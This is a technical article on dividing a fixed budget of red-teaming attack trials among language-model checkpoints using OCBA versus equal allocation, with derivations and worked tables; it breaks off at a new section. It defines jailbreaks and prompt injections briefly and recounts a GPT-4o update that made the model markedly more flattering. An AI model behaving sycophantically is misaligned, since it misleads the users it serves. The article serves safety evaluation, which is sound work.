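# Dividing a fixed red-teaming budget among model checkpoints with optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA)

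## The decision: several checkpoints and a limited number of attack trials

Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) is a rule from simulation research for dividing a limited number of trials among several candidates to pick the best one. In a typical use, an engineer has to choose among factory layouts and can compare them only by running a noisy simulation of each one many times. The engineer uses the early results to decide which layouts to simulate further.

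An AI developer can face a similar problem shortly before releasing a language model. The developer has several saved versions of the model and wants to release the one that attackers can least often push into misbehaving. Identifying that version takes adversarial tests, usually called red-teaming. The developer can run only a limited number of these tests and must decide how to divide them among the versions.

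### Where the candidates come from

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save checkpoints at intervals, so one training run produces many. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained open models on mathematics and commonsense questions and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy.

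Developers do not always choose the last checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses the checkpoint from iteration 1,056,000 as its main base model, although later ones were available from iterations 1,060,000 and 1,064,000. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints produces more candidates. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, states that benchmark scores fluctuated from step to step during the main phase of training. The company averaged recent checkpoints over windows of three different lengths and kept whichever average scored best.

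Those choices concerned capability. The best evidence that the last checkpoint is not always the safest comes from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3. In the branch trained to follow instructions, an early checkpoint gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the harmful requests in one test set and 4.8% in a second, while the final checkpoint did so for 3.9% and 9.8%. The result is a reason to test more than the final version. But because the requests used no attack technique and the checkpoints came from different stages of training, it does not show how much neighbouring late checkpoints differ under attack.

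Candidates can also differ in their training recipe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. In April 2025, such an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days. Its early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. The finished candidate therefore needs its own trials, because a developer cannot work out its safety from tests of the individual changes.

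Outside testers may see a different version of a model from the one users get. According to the *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot of the model to test its refusals, and reported its results on the final checkpoint unless otherwise stated.

### What an attack trial is, and why trials run short

An attack trial is one adversarial attempt on one checkpoint. The attacker might reword a harmful request so that the model no longer refuses it (a jailbreak), or hide an instruction in an email that the model reads during a task (a prompt injection). A judge then scores the response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

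Large developers get their trials from several sources. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders, automated attacks by the company's own red-teaming models, and regression tests, which check the new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

Some of these trials take few resources to run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from the security company Gray Swan, which replayed stored prompt injections against the model in 7,124 runs. A developer whose attacks are all of this kind can often just run more of them, and then it matters little how they are divided among checkpoints.

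Long agent tasks allow fewer trials. In one test of misuse, Anthropic had a model run a simulated social media campaign lasting several weeks, and repeated each scenario only eight times at each level of difficulty. This tested the capability of a version with reduced safety training, so it was not an attack trial in the sense used here, but it gives an idea of the sample sizes that long tasks allow. *Optimal stopping*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that some of the most demanding evaluations now consume hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that faster release cycles leave less time to run them. Expert time before a release is limited too, and more computing power does not add to it. OpenAI, for example, has its own specialists spend significant time with each new model before launch.

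### The attack success rate and its variance

The attack success rate of a checkpoint, written *p*, is the probability that an attack trial on it succeeds. A lower rate is safer, so the best checkpoint is the one with the lowest true rate. The developer can't observe *p* directly, only the fraction of trials that succeeded. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) defines this fraction as the average of the trial outcomes, with a success scored as one and a failure as zero. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the observed fraction is an estimate, while a claim that one system is safer than another is about the underlying probabilities.

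They also point out that *p* is meaningful only once the definition of success, the harmful goals of the attacks and the attacker's working conditions are fixed. The number of attempts is one such condition. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the probability of a successful attack on Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. A developer can compare its own checkpoints more reliably than a reader can compare published figures, because the developer can use the same attacks, settings and judge throughout. But if the judge misreads one checkpoint's answering style more often than another's, the comparison will be biased, and extra trials will make it more precise without removing the bias.

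A score that can only be 0 or 1 has a convenient property. Call the score *X*. Its average is *p*. Since 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the average of *X*² is also *p*. The variance, which measures how much single trials scatter, is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

variance of *X* = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

So the rate determines the variance. A checkpoint with a rate of 50% has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, while a rate of 10% gives 0.09 and a rate of 1% gives 0.0099. In most simulation problems, the average and the variance are separate unknowns, so two factory layouts can have the same average output but different variances. In attack trials, two checkpoints with equal rates always have equal variances, and if both rates are below 50%, the safer checkpoint has the lower variance. The developer therefore has only one number to estimate per checkpoint,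 but any error in it carries over into the variance, and OCBA uses both.

How far an observed rate can be trusted depends on how much the outcomes of single trials vary. After *n* trials, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true rate *p*, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a checkpoint with a true rate of 1% and 100 trials, the standard error is about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself. The formula assumes that trials are independent and the true rate stays fixed, which may not hold for real attackers.

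### The chance of choosing wrongly

When testing ends, the developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest observed rate. The probability of wrong selection is the chance that this checkpoint is not the best one.

Suppose two checkpoints have true attack success rates of 1% and 2%, and each gets 100 trials. The 2% checkpoint shows fewer successful attacks about 18% of the time, and the two tie about 21% of the time. If the developer selects the checkpoint with fewer successful attacks and breaks ties with a coin flip, the probability of wrong selection is about 29%.

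Chang and colleagues describe the same hazard in choosing checkpoints for accuracy, where the apparent winner may owe part of its lead to sampling luck. When they raised the number of test questions from 32 to a little over 300, the mathematics checkpoints they selected by measured accuracy scored 0.32 percentage points higher on fresh questions. Even with the full set, though, they could not establish that selecting a checkpoint this way was better than keeping the last one. The estimated gain was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. When candidates perform almost alike, picking the wrong one does little harm, but the probability of wrong selection counts that mistake the same as picking a much worse checkpoint.

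A developer can fix either the budget or the confidence target. With a fixed budget, it sets the number of trials in advance and tries to minimize the probability of wrong selection. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) frames the choice among models and prompts this way, with an even split of the budget as the baseline. With a fixed confidence target, the developer chooses a tolerable probability of wrong selection, say 5%, and keeps testing until the probability is that low, however many trials that takes.

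*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) uses a confidence target in adversarial testing. Its method searches for the most damaging way to tamper with an AI agent's memory, and stops once it can certify, at a chosen confidence, that the attack it has found is close to the worst. If the search reaches a cap on trials first, the method labels the result "unresolved". OCBA can also combine a confidence target with a budget limit. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) applies OCBA to a military allocation game, and continues sampling until confidence is sufficient or the budget runs out.

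AISI has released a tool, optstop, that uses another stopping rule. It ends testing when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. Finding the best model is a different goal, and it doesn't require a precise estimate for each one, because a developer can rule out a terrible checkpoint with only a rough estimate of its performance.

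The developer has a release date and a limited supply of expert hours, so a fixed budget describes its position more naturally. OCBA in its usual form addresses that case.

### A worked example

The following example has five checkpoints and a total of 2,000 attack trials.

| Checkpoint | True attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A | 2% |
| B | 3% |
| C | 5% |
| D | 10% |
| E | 20% |

The developer does not know these rates and has to find A. The rates are invented, and they are higher than some real ones. Gray Swan's 7,124 runs against Claude Fable 5.1 produced five successful attacks. At that rate, 2,000 trials would yield one or two successes, which is hardly enough to rank the checkpoints. The example fits a model that is easier to attack, or attacks that testers have strengthened.

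There are three views of what the developer should do:

- It should concentrate its trials on the checkpoints that look safest so far, because the close contest between A and B is harder to settle than the question of whether E is any good.
- It should test all five equally, because early results are too unreliable to steer by and every checkpoint then has an equally large record.
- It should ask something other than which checkpoint is best, such as whether any of them is safe enough to release.

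OCBA makes the first view precise by giving a formula for each checkpoint's share of the trials. Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published use of it to divide red-teaming trials among checkpoints. The closest work is about choosing attacks or attacking models. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) covers how to choose the next attack from a fixed library when the number of attempts is limited. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers the choice between an attacking model that needs little computing and one that needs more, given a fixed total amount of computing. Its forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer.

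Language-model research has used OCBA, but not to choose among checkpoints. *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization* (2024) uses it as a baseline for selecting prompts, and *Efficient Budget Allocation for Large-Scale LLM-Enabled Virtual Screening* (2024) uses a variant as a baseline for finding promising drug molecules. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) reduces the scoring needed to compare checkpoints, and did so without changing any selection in its experiments. Unlike OCBA, however, its method doesn't address which checkpoint to test next.

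The case for OCBA in red-teaming therefore has to rest on the general theory of selection, results from these neighbouring problems, and numerical examples like the one above.

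## The case for concentrating trials on the leader and its closest rivals

Suppose the developer in the worked example divides its 2,000 attack trials equally, giving 400 to each of the five checkpoints. The chance that D, with a true rate of 10%, then shows a lower observed rate than A, at 2%, is less than one in a million. For B, at 3%, the chance is about 18%. D and E together receive 800 trials, far more than are needed to show that they are worse than A, while A and B, which account for nearly all the risk of a wrong choice, also receive only 800.

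OCBA moves trials away from checkpoints like D and E towards A and B, and gives a formula for how many to move. In *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, Glynn and Juneja (2018) trace the approach to Chen, Lin, Yücesan and Chick, who in 2000 looked for the division of a large fixed budget that makes a wrong selection least likely when outcomes are normally distributed. According to Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024), in *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation*, the 2000 rule is now one of the most widely adopted in ranking and selection, the branch of simulation research to which OCBA belongs.

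### How the formula arises

The 2000 derivation used a Bayesian model. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same formula with a derivation that is easier to follow and treats the true rates and variances as known.

The developer chooses wrongly when at least one rival shows a lower observed rate than the best checkpoint. No simple formula gives the probability of that, because every comparison involves the same observed rate for the best checkpoint. If A has an unlucky run, it looks worse against all its rivals at once. Cao and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the Bonferroni inequality). So:

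probability of wrong selection ≤ the sum, over all rivals, of the chance that the rival looks safer than the best checkpoint

The right-hand side is the summed pairwise error. It is somewhat too high because it counts a case twice when two rivals both look safer than the best checkpoint.

The next step is to work out each of those chances. Let N_i be the number of trials on checkpoint i, and σ_i² the variance of a single trial, which for attack trials is p_i(1 − p_i). The observed rate is an average of many scores, so it roughly follows a normal distribution with variance σ_i²/N_i. Write b for the best checkpoint and gap_i for the gap of rival i. The difference between the two observed rates is then also roughly normal. It centres on gap_i and has the variance

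V_i = σ_i²/N_i + σ_b²/N_b

The rival looks safer when this difference falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−gap_i/√V_i), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. That probability is 2.3% if the gap is two standard deviations wide and 0.13% if it is three.

The developer now wants to divide the fixed number of trials to minimize the sum of these chances. At the best division, one more trial must reduce the sum by the same amount whichever checkpoint it is run on. If a trial reduced the sum more on C than on B, moving one from B to C would be an improvement.

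Let h_i stand for how fast the pairwise error of rival i rises with V_i. One more trial on that rival lowers V_i by about σ_i²/N_i², and so lowers the sum by h_i σ_i²/N_i². One more trial on the best checkpoint sharpens every comparison, and lowers the sum by (Σ h_i) σ_b²/N_b², where Σ adds over the rivals. Setting all these reductions equal and eliminating the h_i gives the condition for the best checkpoint:

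N_b = σ_b √(Σ N_i²/σ_i²)

Given the normal approximation, this holds for the summed pairwise error at any budget.

Dividing trials among the rivals takes two further simplifications. Each h_i contains the factor e^(−gap_i²/2V_i), multiplied by terms that change much more slowly as trials accumulate. With a very large budget the slow terms stop mattering, and the best division makes gap_i²/V_i the same for every rival. The other simplification is to suppose that the best checkpoint gets far more trials than any single rival. Then σ_b²/N_b is small beside σ_i²/N_i and drops out, which leaves

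N_i/N_j = (σ_i²/gap_i²) / (σ_j²/gap_j²)

for any two rivals i and j. Cao and colleagues justify the supposition by showing that, as the number of candidates grows, each rival's share becomes small compared with the best one's. Five checkpoints are not many, and 2,000 trials turn out not to be a very large budget either.

### What the conditions mean for the five checkpoints

Among the rivals, OCBA allocates trials in proportion to the variance and in inverse proportion to the square of the gap. A rival whose outcomes have twice the variance gets twice as many trials, and a rival with twice the gap gets a quarter as many. The gap is squared because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. This allocation makes each rival's gap equal to the same number of its own standard errors.

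The best checkpoint needs a separate condition because it takes part in every comparison. If it has only one rival, the two get trials in proportion to their standard deviations. If it has several equally close rivals and all the variances are equal, it gets each rival's number of trials multiplied by the square root of the number of rivals, so with four rivals it gets twice as many trials as each of them.

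In the worked example, B has a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 and a gap of 0.01, so its variance divided by the squared gap is 291. The same calculation gives 53 for C, 14 for D and 5 for E. A's figure, 241, comes from the condition for the best checkpoint. Each checkpoint's share of the budget is its figure divided by the total, about 604.

| Checkpoint | Variance of one trial | Gap | Weight | Share | Trials out of 2,000 |
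|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0196 | none | 241 | 40% | 799 |
| B | 0.0291 | 0.01 | 291 | 48% | 963 |
| C | 0.0475 | 0.03 | 53 | 9% | 175 |
| D | 0.0900 | 0.08 | 14 | 2% | 47 |
| E | 0.1600 | 0.18 | 5 | 1% | 16 |

B is the only rival close enough to the leader, A, to matter much, so OCBA divides trials between the two almost as if the others did not exist. B gets more trials than A because its outcomes vary more. This will be common in red-teaming, because a leader with a single close rival gets slightly fewer trials than that rival whenever attack success rates are below 50%. E has the highest variance of the five, so a rule based only on variance would test it most, but OCBA gives it just 16 trials because its gap from the leader is so large.

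### The best fixed split in the long run

The derivation treats observed rates as normally distributed, although an attack trial can only score 0 or 1. *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization* (Glynn and Juneja, 2004) avoids that assumption. It uses large deviations theory, which describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, to find the fixed split of the budget that makes the probability of wrong selection fall fastest as the budget grows.

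Suppose a fraction f_b of the trials goes to the best checkpoint and a fraction f_i to rival i. As the total number of trials T grows, the chance that rival i looks safer than the best checkpoint shrinks roughly as e^(−G_i T), where G_i depends on the two fractions and on how different the two checkpoints are. The probability of wrong selection is at least the largest of these chances and at most that chance times the number of rivals. In the long run, therefore, the smallest G_i, called the error exponent, determines how fast the probability of wrong selection falls.

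To raise the error exponent, the developer must strengthen the weakest comparison. If D's value is higher than B's, the developer can move some of D's trials to A and B, and continue until every rival has the same value. Glynn and Juneja prove that the best fixed split equalizes these values, so that every rival's chance of overtaking the leader shrinks at the same exponential rate. A further condition sets the leader's fraction of the trials, and when outcomes are normally distributed, this condition is the same as OCBA's.

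The value G_i has a fairly intuitive form. For B to look as safe as A, their observed rates have to meet at some value x, through bad luck for A, good luck for B or some of each. Glynn and Juneja measure how unlikely such luck is with a cost per trial. For a success-or-failure outcome with true rate p, the cost is

I(x) = x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p))

G_i is the minimum of f_b I_b(x) + f_i I_i(x) over x, because a rare event nearly always happens in the least unlikely way. Under the best split, if the observed rates of A and B did meet, they would most probably do so near 2.5%, about halfway between the true rates. Those of A and C would most probably meet near 2.2%, because A has so many more trials than C that its observed rate would hardly move and C's would have to fall most of the way.

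*Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) treats OCBA's shares as identical to this optimum. According to Glynn and Juneja's algebra, the two match only when outcomes are normal and the leader's share is far larger than any rival's. Du, Ryzhov and Gao (2025), in *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance*, also describe OCBA as an approximation. The five checkpoints fail the second condition, because the leader, A, has a smaller share than B.

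The approximation still works quite well here. Solving Glynn and Juneja's conditions for the five true rates gives the best split, with about 46% of the trials going to A, 49% to B, 4% to C, 1% to D and 0.3% to E. OCBA gives the distant rivals slightly too many trials. Per 1,000 trials, the error exponent is 0.49 under the best split, 0.46 under OCBA's shares and 0.21 under equal allocation. Once the budget is large, every further 1,000 trials cut the probability of wrong selection by about 37% under OCBA and 19% under equal allocation.

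Assuming normal outcomes can do more harm than this. In one of Glynn and Juneja's examples, the best candidate has a success rate of 92% and its two rivals have 99%. The best split gives 49% of the trials to the best candidate and 25.5% to each rival. Treating the outcomes as normal changes the shares to 66% for the best candidate and 17% for each rival, which by their formula lowers the error exponent by about 11%. When the rates are 50% and 60%, the normal assumption makes almost no difference. Glynn and Juneja conclude that the assumption becomes less reliable as outcomes become more skewed, and the outcomes of attack trials are very skewed when attacks rarely succeed.

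Du and colleagues note that most of the simulation literature assumes normality, and that some researchers defend the assumption as a good approximation in general. Cao and colleagues point to batching, which treats the average of many trials as one observation, so that the observations are closer to normal. But batching does not correct shares computed by assuming normality. Glynn and Juneja had already shown that it multiplies every G_i by the same number, which leaves the best split unchanged.

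### What the shares achieve with 2,000 and 10,000 trials

The error exponent describes how the chance of error behaves as the budget grows without limit, but the developer's budget is fixed. The table gives the chance that each rival looks safer than A, calculated from the true rates with the normal approximation.

| Rival | Equal, 2,000 trials | OCBA, 2,000 trials | Equal, 10,000 trials | OCBA, 10,000 trials |
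|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18.2% | 8.8% | 2.1% | 0.125% |
| C | 1.0% | 4.1% | under 0.001% | 0.005% |
| D | under 0.001% | 3.5% | under 0.001% | 0.003% |
| E | under 0.001% | 3.5% | under 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Sum | 19% | 20% | 2.1% | 0.14% |

With 2,000 trials, OCBA halves the risk from B but does not reduce the overall risk, because it gives C, D and E so few trials that their combined risk is 11%, compared with 1% under equal allocation. E, the worst of the five checkpoints, gets only 16 trials. Attacks on it succeed one time in five, so the chance that all 16 fail is 0.8^16, or 2.8%. E would then have an observed rate of zero, A, with 799 trials, would almost certainly have a higher one, and the developer could release E.

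The sums slightly overstate OCBA's probability of wrong selection relative to equal allocation's, because they count the overlaps twice and OCBA has more of them. The two methods perform almost equally well with or without the double counting. Without it, the probability of wrong selection is about 18% under OCBA and 19% under equal allocation.

With 10,000 trials, the same shares leave about a fifteenth of the summed error that equal allocation does. Equal allocation would need about 22,000 trials to match that. E now gets 82 trials instead of 16, and its chance of a clean record over that many is negligible. C, D and E together add only 0.01 percentage points to the error, so concentrating trials on A and B now has almost no downside.

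The weights in the earlier table add up to about 604, which gives a quick way to judge whether a budget is large. If OCBA divides T trials among the checkpoints, each rival's gap from the leader is √(T/604) times the rival's own standard error. With 2,000 trials the gap is 1.8 standard errors, so one of the developer's several bad checkpoints can easily look good by luck. With 10,000 trials it is 4.1 standard errors, which makes that very unlikely.

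Taken alone, the error exponent wrongly implies that OCBA is well ahead even at 2,000 trials, since e^(−0.91) is 0.40 and the matching figure for equal allocation is 0.66. Shi and colleagues explain that the exponent can mislead because it depends only on the weakest comparison, regardless of how many other rivals there are, and doesn't change with the budget. They derive a more exact expression in which every rival adds its own exponential term, multiplied by a factor that shrinks slowly as the budget grows. In the example, the terms for C, D and E cancel OCBA's advantage at 2,000 trials.

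### How the best division changes with the budget

Cao and colleagues show how much the best division of a budget can depend on its size. They took three designs with average outputs of 1, 2 and 3, where the lowest is best, and gave each a standard deviation of 6. They then searched for the budget shares that gave the best chance of selecting the best design.

| Total runs | Best design | Second | Worst |
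|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| 50 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 200 | 40% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| 500 | 43.6% | 39.6% | 16.8% |

OCBA's formula gives shares of 45%, 44% and 11% for any budget. The best shares approach those figures with 500 runs but are nearly the reverse with 20.

Part of the reason, as with C, D and E, is that trials help more in ruling out bad candidates while the close contest is mostly luck. But this doesn't explain why the best design should get only 10% of 20 runs. That is probably because a candidate with very few runs has an erratic average, which tends to come out either lowest or highest. If the true differences are tiny compared with the noise, an erratic average will be the lowest of three nearly half the time, while three equally steady averages would each be lowest about a third of the time. A developer can't use this without already knowing which checkpoint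 is best.

Other work also finds that OCBA does poorly when the budget is small for the problem. *AlphaRank* (2024) compared OCBA with an AI-based allocation method on three candidates with averages of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, a variance of 1 and only 60 observations. OCBA favoured the better candidates. The AI-based method gave most of the observations to the worst candidate, the one with the lowest average, and picked correctly more often. When the budget was large enough for a confident choice, the two methods divided their observations almost identically. In a simulated case in *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control* (2017), OCBA's chance of a correct selection fell slightly at first as runs accumulated, but later overtook that of equal allocation.

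The response of Cao and colleagues is a rule that takes the total budget as an input. They return to the step in the derivation where OCBA throws away the slowly changing terms, and they keep those terms in approximate form. Each rival's OCBA share then gets multiplied by

(λ − 2 log w_i) / (1 + T/S)

where w_i is the rival's weight (its variance divided by its squared gap), S is the sum of all the weights and T is the budget. The constant λ makes the shares add up to 100%. The condition that sets the best checkpoint's trials stays as it was. A rival that is hard to tell from the best has a large weight, so its multiplier is smaller than that of an easy one. As the budget grows, every multiplier approaches 1 and the rule turns into OCBA.

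For the five checkpoints and 2,000 trials, the multiplier is 0.87 for B, 1.7 for C, 2.3 for D and 2.8 for E. The rule gives 717 trials to A, 841 to B, 291 to C, 106 to D and 45 to E. The summed pairwise error is about 12%, compared with 20% under OCBA and 19% under equal allocation. B still accounts for 10 of those 12 points, but the chance that E looks safer than A falls from 3.5% to 0.1%. So concentrating trials helps at 2,000, as long as the distant rivals keep enough of them. With 10,000 trials the error is 0.15%, about the same as OCBA's.

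### Tests in which the rule has to learn as it goes

All these figures use the true rates, which no developer knows. In practice, OCBA starts with a pilot, calculates each checkpoint's share of the budget from the early results, runs more trials and recalculates. Most of the published tests work this way, although nearly all use normally distributed outcomes.

The largest gain comes from tests by OCBA's originators, who reported a speedup factor above 20 in an example with 210 designs. That was on top of the saving from ranking the designs instead of estimating each one precisely. A developer with five checkpoints cannot expect a similar gain, because equal allocation wastes much less of the budget than it does with 210 candidates, where almost all of it goes to designs that have no chance of being best. In the worked example, even an ideal split could raise the error exponent to at most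 about two and a half times its value under equal allocation.

Chen, He and Yücesan (2003), in *Better-Than-Optimal Simulation Run Allocation?*, ran a test closer in size to the red-teaming problem. They used five designs with average outputs from 0 to 4, a standard deviation of 9 and a budget of 600 runs. Using the true values, they found that the best fixed split was 216, 174, 113, 59 and 38 runs. OCBA's formula with the same values would give about 253, 244, 61, 27 and 15, so here too the best split for a limited budget is more even than OCBA's. They picked the right design 83.6% of the time with the best fixed split and 78.6% with equal allocation.

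Chen and colleagues then updated OCBA's shares as results came in, starting with ten runs per design and adding 20 at a time. OCBA picked the best design 84.8% of the time, slightly more often than the best fixed split, even though it had to rely on estimates. They suggest that this is because OCBA can adjust to its results. If a good design has unlucky early results, for example, more runs can correct the estimate, whereas a fixed split can't adjust. They also changed OCBA's shares at random by up to 3.5% and found that the results moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, so small errors in the shares have little effect.

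Cao and colleagues compared OCBA and their own budget-adaptive rule with equal allocation on several problems, starting with three runs per design. The table shows how often each method picked the best design. The results for the budget-adaptive rule are from the version that plans for the final budget.

| Problem | Total runs | Equal | OCBA | Budget-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 designs, equal variances | 1,000 | 87.6% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
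| 10 designs, better ones noisier | 50 | 38.9% | 38.8% | 39.8% |
| 10 designs, better ones noisier | 3,000 | 90.0% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| 10 sites for two warehouses | 800 | 87.2% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| 500 designs | 80,000 | 78.0% | 83.4% | 94.0% |

OCBA beat equal allocation in every row except the one with only 50 runs for ten designs, where the two tied. On the first problem it needed about half as many runs, reaching 86% after 400 while equal allocation reached 85% after 800. The budget-adaptive rule did better than OCBA throughout, especially with 500 designs. The warehouse problem is the most realistic. It simulates a delivery company for 30 days and measures the proportion of orders that arrive within an hour. But each run averages a month of orders, so its output is much closer to normally distributed than the result of a single attack trial.

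On this evidence, most of the trials should go to the leader and its nearest rival, and few to the clearly worse checkpoints. The exact split depends on the budget. With 2,000 trials, the budget-adaptive rule gives A and B 78% together, C 15%, and D and E a little under 8% combined. With 10,000, A and B get 86% and the other three share the rest. The developer doesn't know at the start which checkpoints are A and B, so it has to use part of the budget for a pilot and rely on its results.

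## The case for testing every checkpoint equally

Equal allocation gives each checkpoint 400 of the 2,000 trials without relying on a pilot, so misleading early results cannot lead testers to assign later trials to the wrong checkpoints.

Equal allocation also makes the probability of wrong selection shrink exponentially as the budget grows, whatever the rates and variances are. Wu and Zhou (2018) point out in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms* that any fixed split has this property, called a positive error exponent, if it gives every candidate some share. A better split could make the probability shrink faster, but with only two candidates the possible improvement is limited.

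### Two checkpoints

Suppose there are two checkpoints with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a fraction f of the trials goes to the first. Under the normal approximation, the error exponent is gap²/2V divided by the total number of trials, where V is again the variance of the difference between the two observed rates. This works out as

gap² / [2(σ₁²/f + σ₂²/(1 − f))]

Under equal allocation f is one half, and the exponent is gap²/[4(σ₁² + σ₂²)]. The best choice of f is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂), OCBA's split for two candidates, which raises the exponent to gap²/[2(σ₁ + σ₂)²]. Dividing the equal exponent by the best one leaves

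(σ₁ + σ₂)² / [2(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

This ratio is 1 when the standard deviations are equal. It never falls below one half, because the square of a sum of two positive numbers is larger than the sum of their squares. So in the long run equal allocation needs at most about twice as many trials as the ideal split.

No other fixed split offers as good a guarantee, because any uneven split has a worst case below half the best exponent. If a developer gives 80% of the trials to the first checkpoint, and nearly all the variance turns out to belong to the second, the exponent is only a fifth of the best one. For this reason, Wu and Zhou call equal allocation the most robust choice for a tester without prior knowledge.

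With attack trials, the loss is usually far smaller than a factor of two. A and B have standard deviations of 0.140 and 0.171, so the best split gives A 45% of the trials and improves the exponent by about 1%. If the developer had only these two checkpoints and 2,000 trials, B would look safer than A 7.6% of the time under equal allocation and 7.5% of the time under the best split.

Even that 1% gain is mostly an artifact of the normal approximation. *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (Wang, Ariu and Proutiere, 2023) gives the exact exponent for two success-or-failure candidates. By that formula, the best split between A and B is 48% to 52%, which beats equal allocation by 0.1%.

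Equal testing works well because the success rate of an attack trial determines its variance. As *Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (2024) explains, when two rates approach each other, so do their variances, and the best split approaches an equal one. Variances differ a lot only when the rates do, and then the better checkpoint is easy to identify. For rates of 0.1% and 10%, equal allocation achieves 60% of the best error exponent under the normal formula. But with 100 trials each, the worse checkpoint would match or beat the better one in fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons.

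Rules that adjust as results come in cannot reliably do better than equal testing. Wang and colleagues prove that if such a rule has a higher error exponent than equal testing for some pair of rates, it has a lower one for some other pair. They first show that a rule that never does worse than equal testing must split its trials almost evenly whenever two rates are nearly the same. Such a rule can go wrong on a pair like A and B if both observed rates happen to be about 2.5%, with B slightly ahead. Because the rule splits its trials almost evenly when the rates look this close, the probability of this outcome shrinks no faster than it does under equal testing.

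The case for equal testing is very strong when a developer is choosing between two checkpoints. However, the theorem concerns very large budgets, and a developer with good reason to expect particular rates could still gain from a rule suited to those rates.

### Where OCBA's advantage comes from

With five checkpoints, equal allocation has an error exponent of 0.21 per 1,000 trials, compared with 0.49 for the best split. Almost none of that difference comes from better knowledge of the variances. If the developer already knew that C, D and E could be ruled out and divided all its trials equally between A and B, the exponent would be 0.52. Equal allocation among all five gives A and B only 40% of the trials, which reduces the exponent to 40% of 0.52, or 0.21.

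OCBA's advantage in this example therefore comes from giving fewer trials to checkpoints that are far behind the best one. As a result, the developer learns much less about those checkpoints.

### What the developer can say about each checkpoint

The table shows how precisely the developer would know each rate after 2,000 trials if the observed rates were as close as possible to the true ones. The 95% intervals use the exact binomial method, which does not rely on a normal approximation.

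| Checkpoint | Trials under OCBA | 95% interval | 95% interval with 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 799 | 1.1% to 3.2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| B | 963 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| C | 175 | 2.4% to 9.5% | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| D | 47 | 3.5% to 23% | 7.2% to 13.4% |
| E | 16 | 4% to 46% | 16% to 24% |

OCBA gives better estimates for A and B, one of which the developer will probably release. But its estimate for E, based on 3 successful attacks in 16 trials, is nearly useless. E's true attack success rate could be close to C's or almost 50%.

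A developer that only wants to release the best checkpoint may not care how precisely the rejected ones are measured. But rejected checkpoints can also show which training change did harm. Suppose D and E differ in a single change to the training data, and the developer wants to know whether it made the model easier to attack. With 400 trials each, the true difference of 10 percentage points is four standard errors, and the developer would almost certainly detect it. With OCBA's 47 and 16 trials, it is only 0.9 standard errors, and chance could easily explain a difference of that size. A developer that tests changes separately before combining them, as OpenAI does, would often want to answer this kind of question.

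Small samples also make it easy to overstate confidence. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually far too narrow in small evaluations. For E's 3 successes in 16 trials, the usual normal formula gives an interval from just below zero, which is impossible, to 38%, which is too low. If all 16 attacks had failed, the formula would give a rate of exactly zero with no margin of error, while the exact method would allow a rate as high as 21%.

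### Two biases in the observed rates

Wide intervals at least warn the reader that a figure is uncertain. The observed rates can also be wrong in a predictable direction.

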